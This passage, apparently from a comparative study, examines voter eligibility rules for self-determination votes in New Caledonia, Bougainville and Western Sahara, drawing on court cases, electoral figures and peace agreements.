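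Information campaigns had mixed results, so in November 2017 the signatories of the Nouméa Accord agreed that officials should register eligible citizens without waiting for applications. A 2018 law required officials to put every eligible citizen living in the territory on the general roll. Since 2015, officials had already been automatically moving people with customary status from the general roll to the referendum roll. The 2018 law extended this to people born in the territory who had lived there for three years. Officials would presume that these people had their interests there unless the evidence showed otherwise.

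That last measure applied only in the year of the first referendum, which left natives without customary status at a disadvantage in any later vote. Parliament renewed automatic registration for them in 2020.

About 95 percent of the names on the referendum roll were added automatically. The burden of proof fell mainly on people born elsewhere, who had to document twenty years of continuous residence. Registration drives also reached many people who did not qualify. By Metzdorf's figures, the general roll grew by 20,557 names in 2018, and the number of people on it who could not vote in provincial elections grew by 13,241.

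### Gillot v. France

Newcomers challenged the restrictions before two international bodies. Marie-Hélène Gillot and 20 other French citizens complained to the UN Human Rights Committee in 1999 that they had been unable to vote on the Nouméa Accord. They had lived in New Caledonia for three to nine years when the vote was held. The committee rejected their complaint in 2002.

They were French citizens on the general roll, and they argued that the right to vote is indivisible, so France could not take it away for some ballots and leave it for others. The committee answered that a difference in treatment is not discrimination if it is based on objective and reasonable criteria and has a legitimate purpose. It held that the criteria were objective because they measured ties to the territory.

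The complainants also argued that the rules had an ethnic purpose. They said France had designed the electorate to suit the Kanak and the Caldoches (long-established settler families), whose leaders had signed the accord, and that this disadvantaged people from mainland France, Polynesia, Wallis and Futuna, and Asia. The committee replied that the 1998 residence rule applied to everyone, whatever their origin. This is convincing for the residence rule, which excluded even two complainants who said they had been born in New Caledonia. France could explain their exclusion only by a possible break in their residence. Customary status is harder to defend this way because in practice it is open only to Kanak, but it was one of eight ways to qualify and did not disqualify anyone else.

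Finally, the complainants said that residence requirements of ten and twenty years were too long. France had required only three years in 1987 and in earlier self-determination votes in what is now Djibouti. That rule was meant to keep out civil servants on short postings, and the complainants said they had come to stay. France answered that only one of the 21 would still be excluded by the end of 2014 if they remained as they intended. The complainants objected that time away might break their residence, though article 218 excuses most of the usual reasons for absence.

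The committee said that it could not set the right length of residence and could judge only whether the required period was excessive. It found that the period was not, partly because missing the 1998 vote had no consequences in the later votes for nearly all of the complainants. That reasoning depended on when the complainants had arrived, so it offers little to someone like Claire, who came in 1995 and could never qualify.

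### Py v. France

The committee had approved the criteria only for self-determination ballots, but France also restricted voting in elections to Congress. Bruno Py, a law lecturer, moved to Nouméa in 1995 to take up a university post that required him to live there. In 1999 officials refused to put him on the provincial roll because he had not lived in New Caledonia for ten years, and he sued France at the European Court of Human Rights.

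The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Py v. France* (2005) records Py's argument that New Caledonia's Congress was a legislature because it passed laws and could create criminal offences, so the European Convention on Human Rights guaranteed free elections to it. He argued that France could not limit these elections to the population concerned because they were not votes on self-determination. He added that his job obliged him to live in Nouméa, so he could not stay registered to vote on the mainland.

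France replied that Congress had too few powers to count as a legislature, because the French state kept the most important ones. In any case, it said, the restriction had the legitimate aim of stopping a mass of recent arrivals from deciding the results, and it had helped to end a bloody conflict. France added that the restriction was temporary and affected only 7.5 percent of voters, most of whom did not mean to stay. As a last resort, it relied on a clause of the convention that allows for "local requirements" in overseas territories.

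The court treated Congress as a legislature but found no violation. According to Bas, it accepted the restriction only because it was transitional and because of the territory's troubled political history. This made the ruling a weaker precedent than it looked. In 2005 newcomers could still expect to vote after ten years, so the court had no reason to consider a rule that would exclude them permanently. Christian Boyer, a campaigner for the excluded voters, told RNZ, New Zealand's public broadcaster, that the decision left open the possibility of a freeze of the electorate.

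### The votes of 2018, 2020 and 2021

The referendums took place on 4 November 2018, 4 October 2020 and 12 December 2021. Each asked voters whether they wanted New Caledonia to accede to full sovereignty and become independent.

| | 2018 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names on the roll | 174,165 | 180,799 | 184,364 |
| Turnout | 81.0% | 85.7% | 43.9% |
| Yes | 60,199 (43.3%) | 71,533 (46.7%) | 2,747 (3.5%) |
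| No | 78,734 (56.7%) | 81,503 (53.3%) | 75,720 (96.5%) |
| No votes as a share of the roll | 45.2% | 45.1% | 41.1% |
| Residents on the general roll but not the referendum roll | about 35,000 | about 34,000 | about 36,000 |

The last row is approximate because it subtracts the referendum roll from the general roll in Metzdorf's table for the same year. By this figure, about one registered voter in six could not take part. Loyalists expected most of these people to vote No.

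Both camps accepted the first two results. More than a decade earlier, a report by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament, had noted that the referendum electorate was no longer in dispute, and that remained largely true. The loyalists regretted the exclusions but had agreed to them, and the FLNKS had got most of the Kanak missing from the roll registered.

The argument over the third vote was about its date. New Caledonia's first deadly wave of Covid-19 began in September 2021 and killed about 280 people, many of them Kanak. The customary senate, a body of Kanak chiefs, declared a year of mourning. The pro-independence parties asked France to postpone the vote until 2022, saying they could not campaign while families were holding funeral ceremonies. The French government said the epidemic was under control and kept the date. The parties then called for a boycott,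 and on the Loyalty Islands, where nearly everyone is Kanak, only about one voter in twenty took part.

Loyalists regard the result as final because the law set no minimum turnout, the abstainers chose to stay away, and the Nouméa Accord provided for only three votes. In 2022 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, rejected a request to annul the vote and held that neither the mourning nor the low turnout had distorted it. The FLNKS has never recognised the result and maintains that a vote on decolonisation cannot be valid if the colonised people do not take part.

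The court ruled on a legal question and the FLNKS's objection is mostly political, so both can be right. The No side won fewer votes in 2021 than in either earlier referendum, and its share rose to 96.5 percent only because independence supporters stayed home. That share is therefore not a measure of opinion, but nothing in the figures suggests that independence would have won with a full turnout. The 2020 result, a No by 9,970 votes, is the best guide to what the electorate wanted.

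### From a sliding roll to a frozen one

The provincial roll became the main dispute after 2021, but the disagreement over it went back to the wording of the Nouméa Accord. The accord let people vote in provincial elections after ten years' residence if they were on the "annex table", a list of residents on the general roll who could not yet vote in them. It did not say clearly whether this meant the 1998 list or one updated every year with new arrivals. A yearly update would create a "sliding" electorate, since new arrivals would qualify in time. Using only the 1998 list would create a "frozen" one, which nobody who came later could ever join.

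The Constitutional Council, which reviews French laws, chose the sliding version in March 1999. It reasoned that the accord could permanently exclude French citizens only if it said so expressly, which it did not. Roch Wamytan, who had negotiated for the FLNKS, later told Metzdorf that the freeze had been implicit and had been left out through clumsy drafting, and that the FLNKS would not have signed without it. Two RPCR signatories insisted they had signed for a sliding electorate. Their account is supported by a 1998 leaflet in which the government promised citizenship to French people with ten years' residence and mentioned no latest date of arrival. Wamytan may still be right about what the FLNKS understood. A possible drafting slip had also decided who could vote in Schleswig, but that vote was over within a year.

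The French parliament amended the Constitution in February 2007 to adopt the frozen version. According to Metzdorf, it did so under pressure from the FLNKS and without an agreement between the parties in New Caledonia.

The number of people excluded grew faster than expected. In 2007 the parliamentary rapporteur, Didier Quentin, forecast that the freeze would keep 712 people off the roll in 2009 and 4,722 in 2014, and another 2007 estimate gave 8,327 by 2019. In 2023 the High Commission, which represents the French state in the territory, calculated that opening the roll to all natives and all ten-year residents would add 25,709 names. About 10,500 of these people were probably natives, whom the forecasts did not count, so Metzdorf's conclusion that Quentin was badly wrong overstates the error. The other 15,000 or so were migrants, compared with the roughly 11,000 that Quentin's method would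 have given by 2023.

Metzdorf also puts the share of people excluded from provincial elections at 23.9 percent in 2023, against 7.5 percent in 1999. These figures aren't comparable because the 2023 figure was calculated against the provincial roll and the 1999 figure against the larger general roll. Measured against the general roll in both years, the share rose from 7.5 to 19.3 percent. The 2023 figure includes nearly 17,000 people who had lived in New Caledonia for less than ten years, whom a sliding roll would also have excluded.

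His argument is stronger for people born in the territory. Under the frozen rule, a young person needed a parent who had been eligible in 1998 or was on the list from that year. A grandparent did not count. As the generation of 1998 aged, fewer young people born there would qualify. In December 2023 the Conseil d'État advised that the electorate would eventually die out, and inferred that the signatories could not have meant the rule to last forever.

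### The 2024 bill and the unrest

The French government took the three No votes as the end of the Nouméa process. In early 2024 it proposed to amend the Constitution again so that people born in the territory and anyone with ten years' residence could vote in provincial elections. The Senate passed the bill in April.

Loyalists saw reopening the roll as a return to ordinary democracy after a temporary exception. The FLNKS believed it broke the 1998 accord before the parties had agreed on a replacement. Congress elects New Caledonia's government, and its members could call referendums under the accord, so its seats had always mattered for independence. Each province has a fixed number of the 54 seats, which limited the new voters' influence. Most of them lived in the Southern province, which has three-quarters of the population but only 32 seats. They could still have shifted seats within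 that province, and they would have become citizens under the accord.

Riots broke out in and around Nouméa on 13 May 2024, while the National Assembly was debating the electoral bill. The deputies passed it the following night by 351 votes to 153. France declared a state of emergency and sent in police and troops, but the violence continued for months. At least 14 people died, most of them Kanak civilians, and the damage came to more than €2 billion. Youth unemployment, a crisis in the nickel industry and the disputed vote of 2021 had built up resentment, but the bill set off the riots. President Emmanuel Macron suspended it in June, and a new government dropped it in October.

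That left the frozen roll in force. Parliament repeatedly postponed the provincial elections due in May 2024 while politicians looked for an agreement. Excluded voters challenged the restrictions before the Constitutional Council, which upheld them in September 2025 (RNZ, 2025).

### Bougival and the provincial elections of 2026

In July 2025 all the main parties signed an agreement at Bougival, near Paris. It would have created a "State of New Caledonia" inside the French constitutional order, with its own nationality and wider powers, and opened the provincial roll to natives and long-term residents. The FLNKS disowned its negotiators' signatures within weeks, largely because the agreement did not lead to independence. Palika and the UPM (Progressive Union in Melanesia), two pro-independence parties that had left the coalition, continued to support the agreement. A further agreement, known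 as Élysée-Oudinot, did not gain the FLNKS's support.

Parliament passed only the least contentious change to the roll instead of the whole package. On 20 May 2026 it adopted an organic law allowing people born in New Caledonia to vote in provincial elections, and the Constitutional Council upheld the law eight days later. Officials added the new voters automatically. Nouvelle-Calédonie La 1ère's *Élections provinciales 2026 en Nouvelle-Calédonie* (2026) gave a provisional count of 10,575 new voters, 9,240 of whom lived in the Southern province.

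Of these 10,575 people, 4,145, or 39 percent, had customary status. The FLNKS had sought the freeze to protect Kanak political weight, but the freeze had excluded thousands of young Kanak. Most of them would have had the right to vote on independence all along, since customary status is enough for the referendum roll.

The roll ultimately gained 10,519 natives, according to Les Nouvelles calédoniennes' *Provinciales* (2026). Les Nouvelles calédoniennes reported 192,584 names on the roll for the 28 June provincial elections, the territory's first since 2019. Residents born elsewhere who arrived after 1998 still cannot vote in these elections, however long they stay, unless they qualify through a parent. Parliament would have to amend the Constitution to let the others vote.

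Les Nouvelles calédoniennes' *Comment l'Éveil océanien et Les Loyalistes-Le Rassemblement ont trouvé un "accord"* (2026) reported that the main loyalist coalition then made a pact with Éveil océanien, a party that belongs to neither camp, to secure a majority in Congress. The two groups set aside their differences over the territory's status.

By September the UPM considered Bougival finished, though it wanted to keep the new state and the nationality for future talks, Les Nouvelles calédoniennes reported in *L’UPM acte la fin de Bougival et se tourne vers 2027* (2026). The FLNKS still opposes both agreements. In November it endorsed the left-wing candidate Jean-Luc Mélenchon for the 2027 French presidential election, according to the same newspaper's *Le FLNKS soutient Jean-Luc Mélenchon et prépare sa réorganisation* (2026). Palika is using its congress of 4 to 6 December to prepare for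 new negotiations.

Those negotiations will not begin before the president's term ends in May 2027. Les Nouvelles calédoniennes' *Avenir institutionnel* (2026) reported that the overseas minister, Naïma Moutchou, told parliament in November that the government would respect the local parties' wish to wait. Moutchou added that this did not mean doing nothing and mentioned changes to the organic law, which also contains article 218.

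No fourth vote on independence is scheduled, and the Nouméa Accord does not provide for one, so the parties or the French parliament would have to create a new procedure and decide who could vote. Officials have not revised the referendum roll since December 2021. If they updated it under article 218, young natives would join it each year, but migrants would still need to have arrived by the end of 1994. In a 2030 vote, someone who had lived in New Caledonia for 35 years could be excluded.

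## Voters at home and abroad in Bougainville's 2019 referendum

Bougainville's peace negotiators, like New Caledonia's, settled who could vote on independence almost two decades before the vote, but they chose nearly the opposite rule. Any adult citizen of Papua New Guinea who had lived in Bougainville for six months could vote, and so could Bougainvilleans who lived elsewhere.

Bougainville is geographically part of the Solomon Islands archipelago. Germany and then Australia governed it together with New Guinea, so it became part of Papua New Guinea at independence in 1975. From 1972 the mining company Rio Tinto operated a large copper and gold mine at Panguna, on the main island. Local anger over environmental damage and the division of the profits led to an uprising that closed the mine in 1989, and then to a civil war in which Bougainvilleans fought each other as well as government troops.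 About 15,000 people died, according to Islands Business' *PNG parliament rejects Bougainville independence vote*. Roughly 350,000 people live in the region today.

The fighting ended in the late 1990s, and on 30 August 2001 the two sides signed the Bougainville Peace Agreement, which provided for autonomy, the disposal of weapons and a referendum. The separatists wanted an early vote on independence and the government wanted none, so they compromised on a delayed, non-binding vote. It had to take place between ten and fifteen years after Bougainville elected its first autonomous government in 2005. Voters would choose between independence and "greater autonomy", meaning wider powers of self-government inside Papua New Guinea.

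### The rule for residents

The agreement covers voter eligibility in one sentence, paragraph 315, which is in the Peace Accords Matrix's *Ratification Mechanism*. Eligibility was to be "the same as for national elections in Bougainville plus non-resident Bougainvilleans", with detailed criteria for non-residents to follow.

Papua New Guinea's parliament wrote the eligibility rules into the *Organic Law on Peace-Building in Bougainville* (2002). Residents had to be adult citizens entitled to vote under the national constitution, and to have lived in a voting district for the six months immediately before applying to enrol. The law set no reference date for residence, but applications closed when the head of state issued the writ, the formal order for the vote, eight to eleven weeks before polling. Polling began on 23 November 2019, so an adult citizen from another province who had moved to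 Bougainville at the beginning of March could vote on its independence. Foreign citizens could not vote in Bougainville however long they had lived there.

Some Bougainvilleans were surprised to learn that outsiders with six months' residence could vote. An objector in The National's *Still confused about referendum* had understood that only Bougainvilleans could vote, and complained that the organisers had recently added these residents. John Momis, then president of Bougainville, replied in The National's *Momis discusses eligibility to vote* that the Bougainville Peace Agreement and the organic law gave them the vote.

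Momis was right about the text, but the objector could point to the 2004 constitution of the Autonomous Region of Bougainville, under which only Bougainvilleans may vote in the region's own elections unless its parliament passes a law to admit other citizens. Without such a law, a newcomer from the mainland could have voted on whether Bougainville should become a state but not for its president.

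### Clan membership as a test

The criteria for non-residents took much longer to settle. The organic law required the two governments to agree on them in writing and to use a dispute procedure if they could not. According to Bougainville News (2018), Bougainvilleans who lived elsewhere were consulted before the Joint Supervisory Body, which includes the prime minister, the president of Bougainville and their chief secretaries, endorsed a text in June 2018. Prime Minister Peter O'Neill and Momis signed the final version on 27 February 2019, nine months before the vote.

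The *Notice under Section 55 of the Organic Law on Peace-building in Bougainville*, published in Papua New Guinea's National Gazette, gave non-residents three ways to qualify to vote in the referendum. They could belong, by birth or customary adoption, to a Bougainvillean clan lineage that owned customary land in Bougainville, be married to a member by law or custom, or have a parent who was a member. They also needed the right to vote in Papua New Guinea.

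The wording of these ties is almost identical to the 2004 constitution's definition of a Bougainvillean. The referendum therefore applied Bougainville's own definition of its people to those who had left and Papua New Guinea's electoral law to those who lived in Bougainville.

A clan lineage is a group of people who trace their descent from a common ancestor and hold land together. Most Bougainvillean communities trace descent through the mother, so a woman's children automatically belong to her lineage, while the children of a Bougainvillean man and a woman from the mainland may belong to none. The parent clause admits those children, but it covers only one generation. If the man's daughter grows up in Port Moresby, the national capital, and has a son with a mainlander, the son does not qualify, because neither of his parents belongs to a lineage. The constitution lets the Bougainville parliament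 relieve hardship that this clause causes.

Bougainville's constitution expressly allows lineages to adopt people who were not born there, have no Bougainvillean ancestors or are not even citizens, though adopted foreigners still could not vote in the referendum. Adoption makes the eligibility test depend less strictly on ancestry than it appears to, and lets the lineage decide who belongs. The rule was also open to abuse because it set no reference date for adoptions or marriages, so in a close contest lineages could have adopted supporters shortly before enrolment closed.

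Officials had to apply the clan test to people in places such as Port Moresby or Brisbane, where neighbours would seldom know which lineage a person belonged to or what land it owned. Residents of Bougainville did not need to pass the test, although in a village the neighbours usually know both.

### Building the roll

The Bougainville Referendum Commission ran the vote. The two governments and their electoral authorities had set it up in 2017, and by law neither government could give it orders. Bertie Ahern, a former Irish prime minister, chaired it, and its chief referendum officer, Mauricio Claudio, had experience of referendums in East Timor and Iraq.

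The commission started with a poor roll. Baker and Oppermann (2020), who belonged to a team of university observers at the referendum, report that observers of Bougainville's 2015 election had noted polling stations turning away up to 30 percent of would-be voters because their names were missing from the roll. Claudio described the plan to improve it in The National's *B’ville voters urged to enrol*. Staff first compared the 2015 roll with local population records. Trained recorders then enrolled people face to face in each of Bougainville's 442 wards, and enrolment of non-residents followed.

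Enrolment was compulsory, and a first offence carried a fine of up to 10 kina (a few US dollars). The commission then displayed a preliminary roll in every ward so people could correct their entries or add missing names. Claudio told RNZ (2019) that by September 2019 thousands had enrolled, transferred or helped remove the names of the dead.

Under the organic law, any voter could object to a name on the same roll by paying a deposit of four kina, which the commission kept if the objection was frivolous. The person named in the objection had a month to answer before the returning officer, the official in charge of the district, decided. People whom officials had rejected or removed could go to a district court. One section of the law gave rejected applicants three months to do so, and another gave them two. Either period could have run past polling day for someone rejected just before the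 writ, and the law did not provide for delaying the vote.

Non-residents had to fill in the same kind of claim. Before signing it, a witness had to check that the statements in it were true, by questioning the applicant or in some other way, and could be fined up to 400 kina for failing to check. Loop PNG reported that the commission required people abroad to enrol in person because it considered this the best way to establish identity. The commission could afford only four overseas centres, and chose them to reach the largest groups. Commissioners acknowledged that some Bougainvilleans would miss out because they lived too far away or had taken another citizenship. Dual citizens could not vote either.

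Some Bougainvilleans living illegally in Solomon Islands stayed away because they feared that enrolling would expose them. Kolova (2020) reports this in *Voter Experiences during Bougainville’s 2019 Independence Referendum*, based on interviews with officials, police and observers. Kolova works for the Bougainville government but writes frankly about the administration's mistakes.

### Polling and the result

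The out-voters of 1920 had to travel home to Schleswig, but Bougainville's non-residents could vote near where they lived. Of the 829 polling places, 29 were in other parts of Papua New Guinea, two in Solomon Islands and two in Australia.

Outside Bougainville, Kolova records mostly administrative problems. In Jiwaka, a province in the mainland highlands, an official held the vote on a Saturday instead of the following Monday and Tuesday, so people who came on the published dates missed it. At Kundiawa, also in the highlands, more than 20 people arrived with slips proving they had enrolled, but only six were on the final roll. The others had to cast provisional ballots, which officials counted only if they later found the voter on the master roll. In Port Moresby and other towns, officials turned away people who had not registered. Teachers and health workers in remote parts of the mainland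 often could not reach a polling place.

Officials inside Bougainville also made mistakes. At a polling place in Buin, they refused provisional ballots to voters who had proof of enrolment. In Buka, an official failed to write down the names of 23 provisional voters, leaving only their signatures to identify them.

Provisional ballots nevertheless resolved most of these cases. Officials accepted 7,528 of the 10,429 cast and rejected the rest. Baker and Oppermann report that people generally considered the roll the most accurate Bougainville had ever had. Transparency International Papua New Guinea's *Bougainville Referendum Observation Report* (2020) draws on visits by nine observers to 28 polling places, mostly near towns. At half of them, the observers saw no one whose name was missing from the roll. They judged the vote free, fair and safe, and Commonwealth observers called it credible,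 transparent and inclusive.

| | Number |
|---|---|
| Residents on the roll before polling | 194,016 |
| Non-residents on the roll before polling | 12,715 |
| Final roll | 207,213 |
| Ballots cast | 181,067 |
| For independence | 176,928 |
| For greater autonomy | 3,043 |
| Invalid ballots | 1,096 |

The first two figures come from The National's *Referendum roll details released*, the final roll from RNZ's *Bougainville referendum voter turnout record high for PNG* (2019), and the votes from Kolova. Turnout was 87.4 percent. The share for independence is usually given as 97.7 percent, which counts invalid ballots in the total. Without them, it is 98.3 percent.

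### Why few people fought over the roll

The majority was too large for any dispute over eligibility to change the result. Independence led by 173,885 votes, so its opponents would have needed almost as many additional voters as took part. Non-residents made up only 6 percent of the roll. Even if all of them had voted for independence, it would still have won without them, by 164,213 votes to 3,043.

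People widely expected a large margin. The war had also removed the group whose eligibility was most likely to be disputed. The mine and the plantations had drawn thousands of workers from the rest of Papua New Guinea, and most of them fled when the fighting began. If they had stayed, Bougainvilleans might have insisted on a long residence requirement, as the Kanak did.

The early agreement helped too. In 2001 the negotiators tied residents' eligibility to the existing election law, which left little room for the kind of argument New Caledonia had about its annex table. When people complained about outsiders, Momis could point to a text that both governments had accepted long before. But this can't be the whole explanation, because New Caledonia's parties also agreed early, and their agreement came under strain when the numbers started to matter.

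The government in Port Moresby had the most reason to want a different electorate, but it had little need for one because the national parliament would make the final decision whatever the voters chose. It could therefore accept a generous eligibility rule with little risk. It assigned 21 scrutineers, who watch the polling and the count on behalf of an interested party, while the Bougainville government assigned 60. If the vote had been binding, with the same rule and the same expected result, the national government might have had a reason to contest the rule or refuse a vote.

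### From the result to the vote in parliament

Section 342 of the national constitution requires the two governments to consult on the referendum result before it goes to parliament. The consultations took almost seven years. They often stalled over parliament's authority, according to *Bougainville independence*, a commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian research institute. Bougainville's leaders considered independence settled, while the national government held that parliament was free to decide. The Era Kone Covenant of April 2022 aimed for a political settlement by 2027 but did not end the dispute.

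In June 2025, the two governments signed the Melanesian Agreement with the help of Sir Jerry Mateparae, a former governor-general of New Zealand. They agreed to recognise the referendum result, respect parliament's constitutional role and look for a peaceful way forward. They also promised not to act unilaterally, as Brucker (2026) notes in *A Turbulent Week for Bougainville*. The agreement allowed the result to go before parliament but did not commit members to approve it.

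By June 2026 the government had settled on requiring a three-quarters majority of all 118 members for ratification, or 89 votes according to PINA's *89 ‘yes’ votes needed in parliament, Final step in Bougainville’s political future* (2026). Parliament began formal consideration in August, as Ledua (2026) reported in *Bougainville vote tests PNG’s constitutional peace process*. On 2 December it rejected ratification by 81 votes to 25.

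The opposition leader complained that the three-quarters rule had set the vote up to fail. But a simple majority of the 106 members who voted would have been 54, and only 25 voted for ratification. The high threshold may have discouraged some members from supporting a motion they expected to lose, but it seems very unlikely that 29 more would have voted for it under a simple-majority rule. The Lowy Institute describes the result as 30 percent support, but the correct figure is just under 24 percent.

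Bougainville's residents and absent clan members voted as a separate electorate in 2019, but the final decision belonged to Papua New Guinea's National Parliament, where Bougainville elects four of the 118 members. The negotiators of the 2001 agreement had provided for both electorates, although they rest on opposite views of who should decide. Papua New Guinea's supporters can argue that the breakup of a state concerns all its citizens. Bougainville's can reply that a vote in which the rest of the country has the last word is a petition and not an exercise of self-determination. Both sides accepted the arrangement to end a war, and no different rule for enrolling voters could have resolved this disagreement.

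After the vote, Prime Minister James Marape called the referendum result clear and historic, and proposed 15 years of wider self-government, with the transfer of all remaining powers to Bougainville. He argued that economic self-reliance should come before independence. Bougainville's government hopes to earn its own revenue by reopening the Panguna mine, though some residents oppose this. After the 15 years, in about 2041, Parliament could reconsider the 2019 result. By then the youngest 2019 voters will be 40, and no one younger will have voted on the question unless Bougainville holds another referendum.

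Earlier in the year, President Ishmael Toroama, a former rebel commander, had rejected reopening the question, saying that voters had already answered it. His government plans to declare self-government in September 2027 and, according to Xinhua's *PNG parliament rejects Bougainville region's bid for independence* (2026), was aiming for full independence by 2030. Peter Tsiamalili, who represents the whole region in the national parliament, said that Marape's plan would need negotiation. It is unclear whether a declaration in 2027 would break the promise not to act unilaterally, since Marape is also offering Bougainville more self-government.

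## The 1974 census and the voting criteria for Western Sahara

Western Sahara has not yet held a referendum on its future, although the United Nations sent a mission there in 1991 to hold one within months. Morocco controls most of the territory. The Polisario Front, a movement of the indigenous Sahrawi people, wants independence. In 1988 both sides agreed that the electorate would come from a census that Spain, then the colonial power, had taken in 1974. They never agreed on how far the electorate could extend beyond it.

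Manby (2020), in *Nationality and statelessness among persons of Western Saharan origin*, attributes the failure to hold the vote to this disagreement. It was probably not the only obstacle, since Morocco also rejected independence as an option on the ballot (Human Rights Watch, 2026).

### From Spanish colony to war

The Sahrawis were traditionally nomads, organised in tribes without a central government. Spain declared a protectorate over the territory in 1884, and later treaties with France recognised the Spanish claim. In 1958 Spain made the territory a province, gave its residents Spanish nationality and told the UN that it had no colonies. The UN nevertheless put the territory on its list of colonies in 1963, and in 1966 it asked Spain to arrange a referendum.

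Spain accepted the idea of a referendum only in 1974, when Polisario, founded the year before, was already fighting a guerrilla war. To prepare for the vote, Spanish officials counted the people present in the territory and found 73,497 Sahrawis in an area larger than the United Kingdom.

King Hassan II of Morocco announced that he would not accept a referendum that offered independence, saying that the territory had always been attached to his kingdom. Mauritania also claimed the territory. At the two countries' request, the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice what legal ties the territory had with them when Spain colonised it.

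The International Court of Justice gave its opinion on 16 October 1975. It found no evidence that either Morocco or Mauritania had held sovereignty over Western Sahara. It found that "some, although only some, of the tribes" had owed allegiance to the Moroccan sultan, and that Mauritania's predecessors had held certain rights, including rights to land. The court concluded that neither kind of tie affected the right of the territory's people to self-determination.

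Hassan interpreted the opinion as support for his claim. Moroccan troops crossed the border within days, and about 350,000 civilians followed in what Morocco called the Green March. In November Spain secretly agreed to hand the administration to Morocco and Mauritania. Spain left in February 1976, and Polisario proclaimed a Sahrawi state the next day.

Mauritania made peace with Polisario in 1979, and Morocco then occupied most of the land Mauritania had given up. During the 1980s Morocco built a series of mined sand walls that enclosed the main towns and the phosphate deposits. Polisario kept a strip of desert along the eastern and southern borders and the refugee camps it still runs near Tindouf, Algeria. By the time the UN tried to organise a vote, the people Spain had counted in 1974 were living on both sides of the walls.

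### The Settlement Plan

In August 1988 the UN Secretary-General, Javier Pérez de Cuéllar, and the Organization of African Unity put a peace plan to both sides, who accepted it in principle on 30 August, with comments. The Security Council approved the plan in 1990, and in April 1991 its resolution 690 created MINURSO, the mission that was to carry it out.

Voters would choose between independence and integration with Morocco, with no option of autonomy. No parliament would make the final decision, whereas Papua New Guinea's did for Bougainville. If independence won, Moroccan troops would begin to leave 24 hours after officials confirmed the result. If integration won, Polisario would have to disband its forces. Because so much depended on one vote, both sides had strong reasons to contest the eligibility of every large group of possible voters.

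The text they accepted appears in the United Nations' *The Situation Concerning Western Sahara* (1990). It gave the vote to "all Saharans counted in the 1974 census taken by the Spanish authorities" who were at least 18. An Identification Commission would be responsible for "carefully and scrupulously reviewing the 1974 census and updating it". According to the *Implementation plan proposed by the Secretary-General*, in the same report, the update was meant "to provide a current basis for issuing lists of qualified voters". The plan also allowed people on the census to vote whether they lived in the territory or had left as refugees or for other reasons.

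The commission would consist of a population expert and three to five specialists in nomadic populations. They would estimate how much the Saharan population had grown since 1974, taking into account births, deaths and "movements of the Saharan population". They would then ask the tribal chiefs to comment on their work. Anyone could challenge the inclusion or exclusion of a name on the published lists, and the Secretary-General would authorise the final version. The 1990 plan gave the commission 18 weeks from the start of the ceasefire. The ceasefire officially began on 6 September 1991, and the UN intended to hold the vote in January 1992.

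Births after the 1974 census could have added almost no voters by January 1992, because anyone 18 or older by then was born in January 1974 or earlier. A complete census would have included nearly all of them. The Sahrawis Spain counted could therefore supply at most about 73,500 voters, minus those who had since died. Any other voters had to be people the census had missed or people who were outside the territory at the time.

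The plan's main sentence gave the vote to everyone counted in the census but did not limit it to them. "Updating" the census could mean removing the dead and adding the few people officials had missed. It could also mean finding Saharans who had moved away before 1974, since the commission had to consider population movements. As with the annex table in New Caledonia, both sides had accepted a text they could later read in opposite ways.

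The status of Moroccans who settled in the territory after 1975 was not in dispute. The plan gave the vote to Saharans, so settlers gained no right to vote by living there. Manby reports that there are now four such settlers for every descendant of the Sahrawis who stayed. The dispute was over people who were absent from the census but who, according to Morocco, were Saharans.

### The five criteria of December 1991

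Morocco acted on its own reading of the voting criteria before the UN had adopted one. In 1991 it moved 40,000 people into the territory and said that they were Sahrawis. Human Rights Watch's *Keeping It Secret* (1995) points out that this broke the UN plan, which allowed Saharans living elsewhere to return only after the commission had established their right to vote. Neither MINURSO nor the Security Council stopped the transfer.

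On 19 December 1991, less than two weeks before he left office, Pérez de Cuéllar issued a report that set out five eligibility criteria, of which an applicant had to meet only one. The people in the last column are invented.

| | Who qualified | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | People on the revised census list | Salek, a phosphate worker whom Spanish officials counted in Laayoune, the territory's main town, and who fled to Algeria in 1976 |
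| 2 | Members of a Saharan tribe who were living in the territory in 1974 but whom the census could not count | Mariem, whose family was far out in the desert with its camels |
| 3 | Immediate family of people who met criterion 1 or 2 | Nadjat, Salek's daughter, born in a refugee camp in 1977 |
| 4 | People born of a Saharan father who was himself born in the territory | Ahmed, born in southern Morocco in 1955 to a father from Smara, a town in the territory |
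| 5 | Members of a Saharan tribe "belonging to the territory" who had lived there for six consecutive years, or for twelve years with interruptions, before 1 December 1974 | Brahim, a herder who lived in the territory from 1960 to 1967 and then moved to Mauritania |

Salek, Mariem and Nadjat all qualify to vote through someone who was in the territory in 1974. Nadjat, who turned 18 in 1995, would have been too young to vote in January 1992. The family criterion mattered more as the referendum was delayed, because more people born after the census were reaching voting age.

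The fourth and fifth criteria admitted people who were not in the territory in 1974, and someone eligible under the fourth need never have set foot there. The fourth criterion was close to a rule of descent, but it covered only one generation and only the male line. People who qualified through their father could not pass eligibility on to their own children. Someone whose mother was born in the territory but whose father was not did not qualify either, unless the mother was living there at the time of the census. The fifth criterion did not specify when the years of residence had to fall, so a stay in the 1920s counted as much as one in the 1960s.

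According to Human Rights Watch, Morocco had proposed letting even the great-grandchildren of people born in the territory vote. It accepted the five criteria immediately, though it thought some of them too narrow. The United Nations' *Question of Western Sahara* (1992) records that Polisario rejected them because they would enlarge the electorate far beyond the census. Later that year, Polisario's representative complained to a UN committee that Pérez de Cuéllar had written the criteria to satisfy Morocco and without Polisario's knowledge.

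The Security Council welcomed his report on 31 December, in a resolution that approved his efforts in general terms. Human Rights Watch thought there might have been good reason to include Sahrawis whom the Spanish had overlooked, but considered his unilateral change to the rule a bad sign for the plan. The procedural complaint seems at least as serious as the substantive one, because an electorate negotiated by both sides might have included Ahmed and Brahim without either side feeling cheated.

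### Two readings of the census

In October 1992, Polisario told the UN committee that the census was the sole basis for the referendum, according to the United Nations' *Western Sahara* (1993). It expected a margin of error of 1 to 5 percent, which would have added at most about 3,700 names. Morocco had submitted a list of 170,000. Even if everyone Spain counted had still been alive, they would have made up only 30 percent of a roll that included both groups.

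| | Polisario | Morocco |
|---|---|---|
| What the census was | Nearly the whole electorate | A reference point for finding all Saharans with ties to the territory |
| Saharans who lived elsewhere in 1974 | Mostly outsiders, apart from a small number of omissions | Part of the same people, whom the colonial borders had cut off |
| Best proof of a tie | Documents that Spanish officials had issued in the territory | Oral testimony and official documents from any source, with equal weight |

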